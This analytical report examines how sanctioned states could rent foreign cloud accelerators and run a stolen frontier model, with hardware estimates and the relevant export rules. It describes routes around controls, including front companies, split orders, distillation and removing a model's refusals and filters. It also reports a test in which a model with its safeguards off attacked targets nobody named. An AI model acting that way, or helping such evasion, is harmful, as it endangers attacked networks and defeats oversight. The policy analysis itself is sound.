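The American embargo on Iran bars US companies and their foreign subsidiaries from supplying almost any service to the country. The main exception online is a general licence that the Treasury widened in September 2022, during mass protests, to help Iranians communicate. It covers messaging, e-mail, video calls and similar services, and the cloud services that support them. It clearly does not cover running a large model for the Iranian government. But it means an American cloud company can lawfully have Iranian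 users, so the company has to check what they are doing as well as where they are.

US law also bars Americans from supplying services to North Korea, and the EU has specifically banned computer services to the country since 2017. UN law is less clear, because the Security Council's ban on computers covers goods and does not clearly apply to rented machines. Governments could interpret the council's 2016 ban on scientific and technical cooperation as covering cloud computing, but they could also read it more leniently.

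A provider in a country that has not sanctioned Russia can rent machines to Russians without breaking local law. But if its chips are American, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now claims some authority over the rental.

### The November 2026 rule and the unfinished Act

The BIS rule that tightened controls on chip shipments to Malaysia and its neighbours also has a worldwide requirement. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced accelerators to any data centre they know provides, or will provide, a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries. These countries, which the regulations call Country Group D:5, include Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA. A company counts as being from one of them if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

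"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800 at its 16-bit speed, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. A B300 is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic and scores between 54,000 and 60,000 based on Nvidia's published speeds, so the limit is 200 to 220 B300s, or fewer than 30 servers.

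Seven hundred and fifty H100s have nearly half the computing power of Russia's five largest pre-war AI machines. BIS says in the rule that it wants to hinder the training of advanced models, but a state that only wanted to run stolen weights might be able to stay below the limit.

Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among linked sites, because BIS counts those sites together. An operator also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers after the chips are in place. Operators already serving them have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain one. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users.

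BIS will review applications for such rentals case by case, whereas it has a policy of denying shipments to Russia. Under the rules, a Russian company therefore has a better chance of getting permission to rent a thousand H100s in Kazakhstan than to import one, though BIS seems very unlikely to approve either.

BIS also claims that part of this was already the law. Since 2023 suppliers have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in an embargoed country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says that this phrase always covered data centres where a company based in such a country remotely used more than half of the computing power. Chinese companies had rented chips in South-East Asia for years on the understanding that it did not. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions "contestable", and National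 Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks them.

It is also unclear whether BIS had the power to make the rule. It had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. The Act would add remote access to the things BIS may control, but BIS would still have to decide which countries, chips and uses to restrict.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had still not passed it in November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

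In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban remote access to the most advanced chips, but the ban would apply to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the Remote Access Security Act does not pass before the new Congress sits in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Until it passes, a data-centre operator that BIS penalises for renting out machines can argue that BIS had no authority over the service.

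### What a provider has to know about its customers

Unlike banks, cloud companies face no general American requirement to verify who their customers are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and record names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. No final rule seems to have followed. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

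The November rule promotes identity checks by regulating chip suppliers. Before selling to a foreign data centre, a supplier has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. An operator that wants more Nvidia servers therefore has a commercial reason to check its customers. The supplier also has to warn the buyer that a later change of use may need a licence, according to National Law Review.

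Nvidia runs location checks on some overseas data centres and says it will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Neither measure does much to identify a Russian or Iranian customer. A location check can confirm that a server is still in Astana, but it doesn't show who has logged in to it.

### Front companies, subsidiaries and friendly states

The simplest way to rent in secret is through a front company. An agent registers a firm in Dubai or Hong Kong, opens a cloud account in its name and pays by bank transfer. The provider sees the firm's registration papers and payment details, the IP addresses users log in from, and how heavily they use the accelerators, but it doesn't learn who is behind the firm unless it investigates. Users can also route their connection through another country. A front company that rents has no hardware to ship, whereas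 Bahram Ostovari's companies allegedly had to sign false end-user statements and forward crates to Iran.

The provider can suspend such an account within minutes, on suspicion alone. Large orders are more likely to arouse suspicion, because a customer that wants hundreds of linked accelerators normally has to negotiate a contract. A front company could spread its order among several providers to run separate copies of a model, since the copies don't need to communicate. Training a large model that way would be far harder. The November rule covers indirect customers, including a firm that provides models for a company in a restricted country, as the law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But below the limit of 12 million units, the supplier has no duty under this part of the rule.

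Analysts fear that North Korea might also use front companies to rent accelerators. In 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), Hyuk Kim of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies noted that services such as Google Colab and Microsoft Azure offer access to A100s and H100s. He warned that cloud computing could undermine sanctions that focus on physical goods and urged governments to talk to providers about screening new customers.

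Kim warned that North Korea could do this but reported no case of it. Data Center Dynamics opened its article on the study by saying that North Korea "could be using" the cloud to train military AI, but added that the study accused no specific provider. Later that year, 38 North still considered it uncertain to what extent North Korea was acquiring AI technology abroad.

The warning is still plausible. North Korea already has brokers to convert the money it steals, and some of its IT workers at foreign companies presumably have access to their employers' cloud accounts. They could use such an account to try out a small model, but an employer would soon notice a bill for hundreds of H100s.

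A subsidiary abroad is more respectable because it has an office, staff and an obvious reason to rent computers, and the provider usually knows who owns it. BIS looks at where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, so it treats the Kazakh subsidiary of a Moscow company as Russian. It applies the same test to chip purchases, and in 2026 it reminded sellers that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence too. *The U.S. is closing a loophole that let Chinese firms buy Nvidia* (Tolomia, 2026) cites one source in the supply chain who thought that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone to such buyers by then.

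A local firm with no Russian owner is harder to catch because it can rent machines in its own name and let a Russian partner use them. The November rule covers control as well as ownership, but an informal agreement doesn't appear in a company register. The provider can still end the contract as soon as it finds out. If the local firm owns the servers, there is no provider to notice that a Russian partner is using them. The landlord sees only how much electricity the firm uses. Stopping the firm would require persuading the landlord to cut the power or the host government to seize the machines.

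A state could also use part of a cluster that another government owns or sponsors, under a political agreement. The operator would know who the customer was and could monitor its activity as closely as any other provider could, but the arrangement would be kept secret from everyone else. Only the host government could end it quickly. The United States could refuse licences for more chips and blacklist the operator, and Nvidia could withdraw its support, but the installed servers would keep working.

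The United States is also slow to blacklist companies, even ones it has long suspected. Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department added the company to its trade blacklist about a year later, on 23 November 2026.

### The Russian decree of 2 November 2026

Until recently, Russian companies also had domestic reasons to avoid foreign data centres. Russian law requires them to keep citizens' personal data on servers inside the country, and the authorities have pressed them for years to rely less on foreign technology. The October drone strikes made it look dangerous to depend on data centres inside Russia.

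Putin's decree of 2 November allows Russian companies to use foreign data centres temporarily, to keep the information systems of Russian citizens and companies running. A new government subcommission will decide when they may do so, and the Federal Security Service (FSB) must agree, according to Vedomosti.

The decree also orders privately owned data centres in Russia to reserve 10% of their space and capacity. They can keep using the reserve, but must hand it over within a day if the subcommission asks, at a price the subcommission caps. TechRadar's *Russian data centers ordered to save 10% of capacity for state use* (2026) describes the reserve as for government systems. Vedomosti describes it as also for private companies' systems, which is probably right, since TechRadar took its account from a Ukrainian outlet.

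The decree removes an obstacle only on the Russian side. Foreign providers can still refuse Russian customers, and their governments can still forbid the business. The decree is meant to keep existing services available during the war, and Vedomosti's account doesn't mention training AI models. A company could perhaps use the same permission for AI work, since running an assistant such as Yandex's Alice is also an information service. The FSB would also have to approve that use, and would presumably ask what data the foreign host could read.

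American policy towards Russian computing may also change. On 16 October Kirill Dmitriev, a Kremlin representative, said that Moscow and Washington were discussing joint data-centre projects that might use Russian nuclear power. Dmitriev's job includes promoting such deals, so his remark is weak evidence that they will happen. But if the United States agreed to one, it would find it awkward to punish Kazakhstan for renting servers to the same Russian companies.

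### Kazakhstan's welcome to Sberbank and Yandex

Kazakhstan is the most plausible place for Russian companies to rent accelerators in large numbers. It borders Russia, has not joined the sanctions, and is about to receive many of Nvidia's best chips. On 26 November its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, attended Sberbank's AI conference in Moscow. He told Putin that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in the Kazakh market and could rely on "our comprehensive assistance", as Bryanski reported.

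A month earlier, during a visit to Astana by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Kazakh financial group Freedom Holding had said it was ordering up to 300 B300 servers. The full order would contain 2,400 accelerators, eight per server. Each accelerator has about 2.3 times the 16-bit speed of an H100, so the full order would have more than three times the computing power of Russia's five largest pre-war AI machines.

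They would be the first cluster in a $2 billion "Sovereign AI Hub", which Freedom is developing under an agreement with Kazakhstan's AI ministry. Freedom is the hub's main financier and will operate it. Freedom Holding (2026) said in a press release that the site would have 100 megawatts of power and that the first cluster would open as a public cloud in 2027. Its chief executive, Timur Turlov, says demand is already twice the first stage's planned capacity, and that large clients are willing to sign five-year leases. The clients are not named in the press release.

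Another Kazakh project is much larger than Freedom's order. Firebird has obtained an American export licence for 45,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, for a data centre it is building with the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom, according to UA.News' *Firebird.ai gets license for 45,000 Nvidia GPUs for Kazakhstan*. The first phase should open in the third quarter of 2027. Chips for Kazakhstan need a licence because the country was already on one of BIS's restricted-country lists. BIS can attach conditions to such licences, including a ban on Russian customers. No public source shows what conditions Firebird accepted, or whether Freedom has a licence for its own order.

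Suppose Sberbank asked to rent 30 servers, a tenth of Freedom's first cluster. Freedom would need a licence because that exceeds BIS's limit. Treasury sanctions are a more serious obstacle, because Freedom's parent company is incorporated in Nevada and listed on Nasdaq, and it cannot do business with a bank that the Treasury has blocked. Freedom also runs a brokerage that depends on American markets, and Turlov gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business ties with Russia. If Turlov is right that Freedom has twice as many customers as it can serve, it has little reason to risk its access to American markets for Sberbank.

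A small Russian company that isn't under sanctions would have a much better chance. It could rent five servers through a Kazakh software firm and stay far below the limit. Freedom's existing cloud business has more than 3,400 clients, and its new public cloud will presumably attract many small customers whom nobody examines closely. Many Russian companies already have offices and staff in Kazakhstan. Tokayev calls Yandex the country's biggest employer, though that seems plausible only if he is counting taxi drivers and couriers.

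There is no public evidence that any Russian company will use Freedom's cluster. Sberbank and Yandex have not said whether they will move services abroad. Kommersant reported, citing unnamed sources, that Sberbank's chief executive, Gref, regularly discusses AI with Tokayev and often visits Astana. Sberbank did not comment. Tokayev's offer concerned the Kazakh market, so it could mean only that Sberbank would sell its AI model to Kazakh businesses.

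Kazakhstan wants more chips, which gives the United States some influence over it. In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. In July it became a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. According to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, it is so far the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that has also joined WAICO. A draft State Department note reportedly said that WAICO members could not take part in Pax Silica, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio later said that Central Asian countries could work with any state on AI infrastructure. Because the United States let Kazakhstan join both, it may find it harder to insist that the country turn away Russian customers.

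### Whether a thief would use rented machines

If one of the three states stole the weights of a frontier model, it would have good reasons to run them on rented machines. Such machines are available within days, include newer chips than most of those in Russia, and are unlikely to be hit by Ukrainian drones. Export law would do little to stop the state from moving the weights. BIS once had a classification for the weights of advanced AI models, but it never enforced the rule that created it and deleted the classification in November 2026. A prosecutor would have to rely on laws against hacking and theft.

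A thief who rented computing power abroad would have to put a copy of the model on someone else's machines. A customer can encrypt the weights in transit and on disk, but an accelerator has to decrypt them to compute with them, and whoever controls the machine may be able to copy them at that point. If Russia rented machines in Kazakhstan, it would risk sharing the weights with Kazakhstan, and perhaps with any intelligence service that had an agent in the data centre.

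Nvidia's recent chips partly protect customers from a spying host through a feature called confidential computing. The chip blocks the data centre's software from accessing its memory and produces a signed certificate showing that it is a genuine Nvidia product running in the secure mode. The customer checks the certificate before sending the key that unlocks the weights. This makes spying harder, though a host with physical access to the machine has more options than one that can only use software. A thief who uses the feature also has to rely on Nvidia, which issues the underlying certificates and can revoke them.

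Even without copying the model, the host can see when the users are busy, how much memory they use and where their traffic goes. If it can also read their questions, it may learn which networks a hacking unit plans to attack or which weapons a design bureau is working on. For an intelligence service, exposing such work might be worse than losing exclusive use of the model.

An honest provider would find it hard to tell that a customer's model was stolen, because large language models put similar loads on a machine and many companies run them. The victim could give providers a digital fingerprint of its weight files to search for, but slightly changing or encrypting a file changes its fingerprint. The provider would be more likely to learn of the theft from an intelligence agency that had traced the thieves to it.

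The provider could then cut the users off at once, or leave the account running and watch it. The police could seize the disks, which might show who had used the model and for what. The thief would still have other copies of the weights and could try another provider, but the interruption would hurt any army or ministry that relied on the service daily.

Rented machines therefore suit short, intense jobs better than long-running ones. A hacking group could run a stolen model for a week during one operation and then abandon the account. A state could also rent machines for a few weeks, have the model write millions of worked answers, and train a smaller model on them to run at home, a technique called distillation. The smaller model would be less capable, but no foreign host could switch it off.

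Russia has enough accelerators at home that it would probably keep stolen weights there and use foreign machines, if at all, for work it didn't mind a provider seeing. Iran and North Korea have far fewer known accelerators, so they would have more reason to rent. They would also find it harder, since almost any provider that discovered who they were would have to cut them off or face American penalties. North Korea has the most practice at hiding its identity, and it might accept the risk of losing an account it could replace in a few days.

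## How much hardware a stolen frontier model needs

One eight-GPU server can probably run a stolen frontier model well enough for a small team. Keeping thousands of AI agents running takes between a dozen and a few thousand servers, depending mostly on how new the chips are. Running a chatbot for a whole country takes hundreds of servers. Training a better model than the stolen one takes more accelerators in one place than Russia, Iran or North Korea is known to have.

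Developers of closed models don't publish their models' sizes, so the calculations below use an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes this model, which has 1.05 trillion parameters and was released by the French company on 5 November 2026. The best closed models could be several times larger, so the calculations also cover a hypothetical model five times the size.

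### Fitting the weights into memory

For a model to run at a useful speed, its weights should fit in the accelerators' own memory. The memory they take up is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Mistral Large 4 takes up 1.05 terabytes at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter and 0.53 terabytes at 4 bits.

The table shows how many servers or cards it takes to hold the weights alone.

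| Hardware | Memory | 1.05 trillion, 8 bits | 1.05 trillion, 4 bits | 5.25 trillion, 8 bits | 5.25 trillion, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Server with eight H200s | 1,128 GB | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Server with eight B300s | 2,304 GB | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| One 8 GB gaming card | 8 GB | 132 | 66 | 657 | 329 |

Some of these configurations leave little spare memory. The 8-bit weights leave only 78 GB free on an H200 server, and real files tend to be a little larger than the formula predicts. Nvidia lists the download for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, at about 865 GB. At exactly 4 bits per parameter it would be 800 GB, but developers usually keep the most sensitive weights at higher precision. If the 4-bit Mistral model exceeded its estimate by the same proportion, it would take about 570 GB and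 leave 70 GB free on an H100 server.

Anyone who could get a single AI server would use it to run the model instead of linking 66 gaming cards. The graphics cards named in North Korean research papers have 72 GB of memory in total, about an eighth of what the model's 4-bit file needs.

A patient user could run Mistral Large 4 on a desktop computer or an ordinary server, because the model uses only 52 billion of its parameters for any one step. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that its network consists of many specialised parts ("experts") and each step goes through a few of them. At 4 bits per parameter, each step reads about 26 GB of weights. A desktop computer that fetched them from a fast solid-state drive, at about 7 GB a second, would take nearly four seconds per step and about an hour to write a page or two. An ordinary server with a terabyte of memory and no accelerators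 could manage perhaps ten steps a second for a single user, though it would first need several minutes to take in a long document. That might be enough for occasional questions about a weapon design, but it is far too slow for most work that involves reading thousands of files.

### Working memory for each conversation

Language models read and write tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. A model stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store, called the KV cache, shares the accelerators' memory with the model's weights.

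In one common design, each layer of the network stores two lists of 1,024 numbers for every token, which takes 4,096 bytes at two bytes per number. A model with 60 layers would need about 0.25 MB per token, or roughly 250 GB for a conversation of a million tokens, the longest that Mistral Large 4 accepts.

AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own and call tools such as a code editor, accumulate much more text than most conversations with people. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents, in which the average request contains about 27,000 tokens. *InferenceX Articles*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a similar test that the firm built from real sessions, with a median of 140,000 tokens. In the common design, 70 GB of free memory would hold ten agents at 27,000 tokens each,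 or two at 140,000.

Newer designs need much less working memory. According to DeepSeek's technical paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the V4 models need about 2% as much as the common design when a conversation reaches a million tokens. They compress the stored results and keep most of them at lower precision. In practice, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports a B300 set-up that kept about 43 million tokens in the accelerators' memory while serving 384 agents at once.

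A thief has only limited control over how much memory a stolen model uses per conversation. Serving software can store the model's intermediate results at 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory these results take. But the model's designers decided how many numbers it stores per token, and changing that would generally require retraining. Two closed models with the same number of parameters could differ tenfold or more in how many long conversations fit on a server.

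### What compression costs in quality

Developers typically train models with 16-bit numbers, or increasingly 8-bit ones, and compress the weights afterwards. To compress them to 4 bits, a program divides them into small blocks, stores a scale for each block, and rounds every weight to one of 16 values on that scale. This rounding introduces small errors throughout the network.

Halving a model's precision from 16 bits to 8 does almost no harm. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites a test in which this changed a small Llama model's score on predicting text by about 0.02%. Going down to 4 bits is riskier. Mistral AI's page for a 4-bit version of its previous large model, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4*, says that this version performs much like the 8-bit one on most work but gets worse when the context exceeds 64,000 tokens. Mistral recommends the 8-bit weights for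 those cases.

Long agent sessions often exceed that length, so 4-bit compression may degrade the model in the tasks where a cyber unit most needs it to be reliable. The unit could use 8 bits instead, which takes roughly twice the memory. The developer may also have already solved the problem. DeepSeek distributes V4 Pro with most of its weights at 4 bits, so running that file unchanged causes no further loss of quality.

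### Why one server can answer many people

To produce one token, the server reads all the weights used for that token and does a little arithmetic with each. Reading takes most of the time. If 50 users are waiting, the server can read each weight once and apply it to all 50 conversations, which takes only slightly more time than serving one. Engineers call this batching. SemiAnalysis compares it to a bus, which carries each passenger more slowly than a race car would but at a far lower cost per passenger.

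Serving each user faster greatly reduces the total output of the hardware. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the total output per accelerator from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Any claim about how many users a server supports therefore means little unless it specifies the speed per user. Twenty tokens a second is faster than most people read.

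Mixture-of-experts models benefit more slowly from larger batches than dense models do. Different tokens go to different experts, so a larger batch makes the server read more of the model. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) describes how a large enough batch makes a system load nearly all of DeepSeek V3's 671 billion parameters, even though each token uses only 37 billion. Such a model runs most cheaply when it serves very many users and is split across several linked servers, so that each accelerator holds only a few experts.

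A small group that steals a model will use its hardware inefficiently. It has to load the full weights even for five users, and most of the server's capacity will sit idle. The waste hardly matters to such a group, because it is buying one server either way.

### From servers to users

In early 2025, DeepSeek published the most detailed public account of a large AI service, its own. Over 24 hours the system took in 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, at 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). It reused stored results for more than half of the input. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports that the service used about 227 eight-GPU servers on average and 278 at peak. The servers ran on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips.

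DeepSeek generated 168 billion tokens in a day, an average of 1.9 million a second. At 21 tokens a second per user, it was generating about 90,000 answers at once, or 400 per server.

DeepSeek's engineers were unusually good, but others soon caught up with them. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how the team behind SGLang, a free program for serving models, matched DeepSeek's performance on 12 rented H100 servers. Each server produced 22,300 output tokens a second. A state that stole a model with a familiar design could use the same software.

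Models have since grown, and so has the work people give them. Several newer measurements bear on a model of around a trillion parameters or more:

- Kimi K2, a family of Chinese open models with about a trillion parameters, is closest in size to Mistral Large 4. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Chip comparison* gives 949 tokens a second per H200 at 4 bits, when each user receives 32. That total includes the text the model reads. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, it works out to about 26 simultaneous answers per server.
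- For the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip Comparison* gives H200s about 117 short chats at 13 tokens a second each, 79 at 19, or 52 at 26. The throughput figures imply that this is for one eight-GPU server.
- On long coding tasks, Nvidia reports only 1.4 agents per H200 with V4 Pro, or 11 per server, against 57.5 per accelerator for its GB300 system, which links 72 new chips in one rack.

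The true gap between the GB300 and the H200 is probably less than fortyfold. Nvidia sells the GB300, so it has an incentive to publicise a large gap. The numbers come from Artificial Analysis's benchmark, but Nvidia submitted its own tuned set-up for the new chips, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200 set-up and warned that the older chip might be capable of more. The two companies also list different speed requirements for the test. Still, SemiAnalysis's result of 384 agents on B300s confirms that the gap is big. SemiAnalysis attributes it to the H200's smaller memory. When many agents run at once, their stored results overflow into the server's ordinary memory, causing unreasonable delays.

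Memory also helps explain why two chips with the same processor perform so differently. At a speed of 50 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 tokens a second per H100 for DeepSeek's older R1 model, while its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 per H200. R1 takes 671 GB at 8 bits, slightly more than an H100 server's memory, so operators have to split it between machines. The two tests used different software, which may account for part of the thirteenfold gap.

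### Four things a thief might do with the model

Based on these measurements, the table gives rough estimates of the hardware needed for four uses of a model with one to two trillion parameters. Any entry could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

| Use | Load | B300 servers | H200 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cyber or weapons team | 10–50 agents | 1 | 1–5 |
| Research or coding agents | 5,000–30,000 agents | 13–80 | 450–2,700 |
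| National chatbot | 90,000 answers at a time | About 200 | About 1,200 |
| Training a successor | Two to three months of computing | 160–2,700 | 375–6,250 |

A few agents can already do a good deal of research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine copies of its Claude model an open-ended problem in AI safety and let them propose hypotheses, run experiments and share findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they closed 97% of the performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. By Nvidia's figures, nine agents would fit on one H200 server. The result may overstate what agents can do in most research, because Anthropic chose which experiment to publish and the problem had a clear score, which suits agents.

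Cyber evaluations test abilities closer to those a thief would want. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, carried out a complete supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, even though nobody had asked it to attack those targets. The previous OpenAI model the institute tested did so in 6.3%. A simulation lacks the alert defenders of a real network, but an attacker can try again after a failure, and each attempt needs only a small part of a server. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue for governing AI through control of computing power, but they acknowledge in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that dangerous uses needing little compute will probably require other kinds of control.

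For the second use, one benchmark is Anthropic, which reportedly runs about 30,000 agents at once for internal work. At 384 agents per server, that would take 78 B300 servers, close to the 80 that Foshan Runli advertised on Telegram. By Nvidia's figures, it would take about 2,700 H200 servers, more than the Mumbai company reportedly sold to Russia in 2024. A state with old chips could run only hundreds or a few thousand agents.

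Agents that do AI research also need accelerators for their experiments, and those could easily outnumber the ones that run the agents. Anthropic's nine-agent project used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 for each hour an agent worked. SemiAnalysis puts the retail rent of an H200 at about $2 an hour, so that would rent about eleven H200s for every agent. Some of the bill may reflect Anthropic's prices for using Claude, but much of it was presumably for experiments. Agents that look for flaws in software or analyse stolen documents don't need these extra accelerators.

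DeepSeek's 2025 traffic is a convenient model for a national chatbot. If an average user reads 5,000 tokens of answers a day, or around ten moderate-length answers, 168 billion tokens a day would serve 34 million people. The H200 entry assumes 79 short chats per server. The B300 entry uses SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B300*, which gives a peak of 10,053 tokens a second per accelerator, again counting input. Both entries leave out the spare servers any public service needs for busy evenings and breakdowns. Answers with long hidden reasoning would raise the numbers several times over.

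Nvidia's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* says that Mistral trained its previous large model on 3,000 H200s, which would fill 375 servers. Suppose a state used an identical cluster to train a model like Mistral Large 4, with 52 billion active parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, so the total is 6 × 52 billion × 20 trillion, or about 6 trillion trillion operations. If the H200s reached 40% of their peak speed, the job would take two months.

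Repeating Mistral Large 4's training run would only produce a model that Mistral already gives away. A successor five times larger, trained on five times as much text, would take 25 times as many operations, which would occupy 50,000 H200s for three months. Developers also use a lot of compute on experiments and failed runs before the final one. A thief could avoid most of this computation by training the stolen model further on, for instance, Russian military documents or hacking tasks. A few dozen servers might be enough for that, but the result would be a specialised version of the stolen model rather than a new generation.

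If the stolen model were five times larger, each of the three uses that only run it would need at least five times as much hardware, because each token would require five times as much reading from memory and arithmetic. The larger weights would also leave less memory for conversations, so the hardware needed could increase tenfold. A small team would then need a few servers instead of one, and 30,000 agents would need 400 to 800 B300 servers.

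### What the weights leave out

A file of weights is a long list of labelled tables of numbers. To run the model, an engineer needs a program that applies the tables in the right order and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbered tokens the model learned. If the design resembles a published one, the labels and sizes of the tables reveal most of what the program has to do, but an unusual design could take weeks to work out. A thief with enough access to a company to copy the weights might well have copied the code too.

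A program that gives correct answers can still be far too slow if nobody has tuned its routines for the model and chip. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, runs well on new hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports a peak of 12,566 tokens a second per accelerator. On the older H200, the model can barely handle agent work. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes this partly to the model's size and partly to the fact that nobody had written routines tuned for the H200. Everyone involved had the weights and full documentation, so a thief with H200s and an undocumented model of that size would be in a worse position.

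Even minor details can delay a team by days. Nvidia warns engineers installing a later version of V4 Pro that they must store its working memory in one particular 8-bit format. Nvidia also leaves a common method of speeding up generation switched off on H200s, because it made this model perform much worse. Engineers at the company that built a model already know such things or can ask a colleague.

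The stolen model could do some of this work itself. Coding agents are good at tuning known types of routine, according to SemiAnalysis, but new kinds of optimisation still need an expert. Russia has such experts at Yandex and Sberbank, which run their own large models. Researchers in North Korea and developers in Iran have adapted small foreign models, but running a frontier model across dozens of linked servers takes different skills. Neither country has shown publicly that it has people who can do this, though either could hire some.

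To work as an agent, a model also needs software that lets it run commands, search files and recover from mistakes. Companies keep refining this software together with the model. Free versions exist, and a hacking unit would want its own tools anyway. The thief gets no later corrections for faults in the model. Some safeguards, such as the filters that screen users' requests, are separate programs that stay at the company, so the thief can run the model without them. The thief can also train away much of the model's own tendency to refuse to help with attacks.

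### Older chips and Huawei's Ascend

Weak processors reduce inference output less than their peak speeds suggest. The H20, which Nvidia designed to satisfy American export rules for China, has only 15% of the H800's peak speed at 16 bits but more memory. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 5,700 output tokens a second per H20 server with DeepSeek R1, while DeepSeek got 14,800 from each of its H800 servers. The tests differ somewhat, but the H20 servers produced nearly 40% of the output with chips that have 15% of the speed. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that in training, a chip's memory can matter more than its speed, and that better software keeps making old hardware more useful.

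Russia's pre-war A100s fit this pattern. The 4-bit Mistral model just fits on a server with eight 80 GB A100s. Mistral compressed its previous large model to a 4-bit floating-point format that the A100 has no circuits for, but the free program vLLM has routines that expand the weights as the model runs. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* says that with these routines, the 4-bit version runs as fast as the 8-bit version on A100s and H100s and uses less memory.

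The Yandex and Sberbank supercomputers have about 430 servers with the larger A100s. If operators joined them in pairs, each pair would have slightly more memory than an H200 server and around 60–80% of its speed. At 11 coding agents per H200 server, all the pairs together could run roughly 1,500 to 2,000 agents, or fewer if the links between servers slowed the work. This estimate assumes that all of Yandex's machines are working again after the October drone strikes and that Yandex and Sberbank would give up their machines entirely.

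Chips older than the A100 are much less suited to running such a model. Each server in Sberbank's first supercomputer has sixteen V100s with 512 GB of memory in total, slightly too little for the 4-bit weights. The V100 and the cards in the North Korean papers also lack hardware for bfloat16, the 16-bit number format that most recent models use for some of their calculations. Engineers can work around this, but converting to another format can cause errors in very large models, and each workaround slows the machine further.

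An eight-chip server with Huawei's Ascend 910C would have enough memory for the stand-in at 4 bits, since each chip reportedly has 128 GB. Its speed is harder to estimate because the main public benchmarks cover Nvidia and AMD hardware. AMD's experience is perhaps the best guide, since its chips also run without Nvidia's CUDA software. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek V4 ran very badly on AMD accelerators at release, but that AMD's engineers made it more than a hundred times faster within 26 days. On the Kimi K2 models, AMD's MI355X now produces 68% more tokens per chip than Nvidia's H200 at the same speed per user.

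Huawei's engineers could presumably do the same for an Ascend chip, but they would be less likely to help a Russian or North Korean customer with a stolen American model, since that would expose Huawei to blame for the theft. Without Huawei's help, a port might take months and reach perhaps half the speed, so the customer would need twice as many servers. A small team would still need only two or three, but running 30,000 agents could require thousands of extra chips and a far more conspicuous purchase.

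### How quickly a stolen model ages

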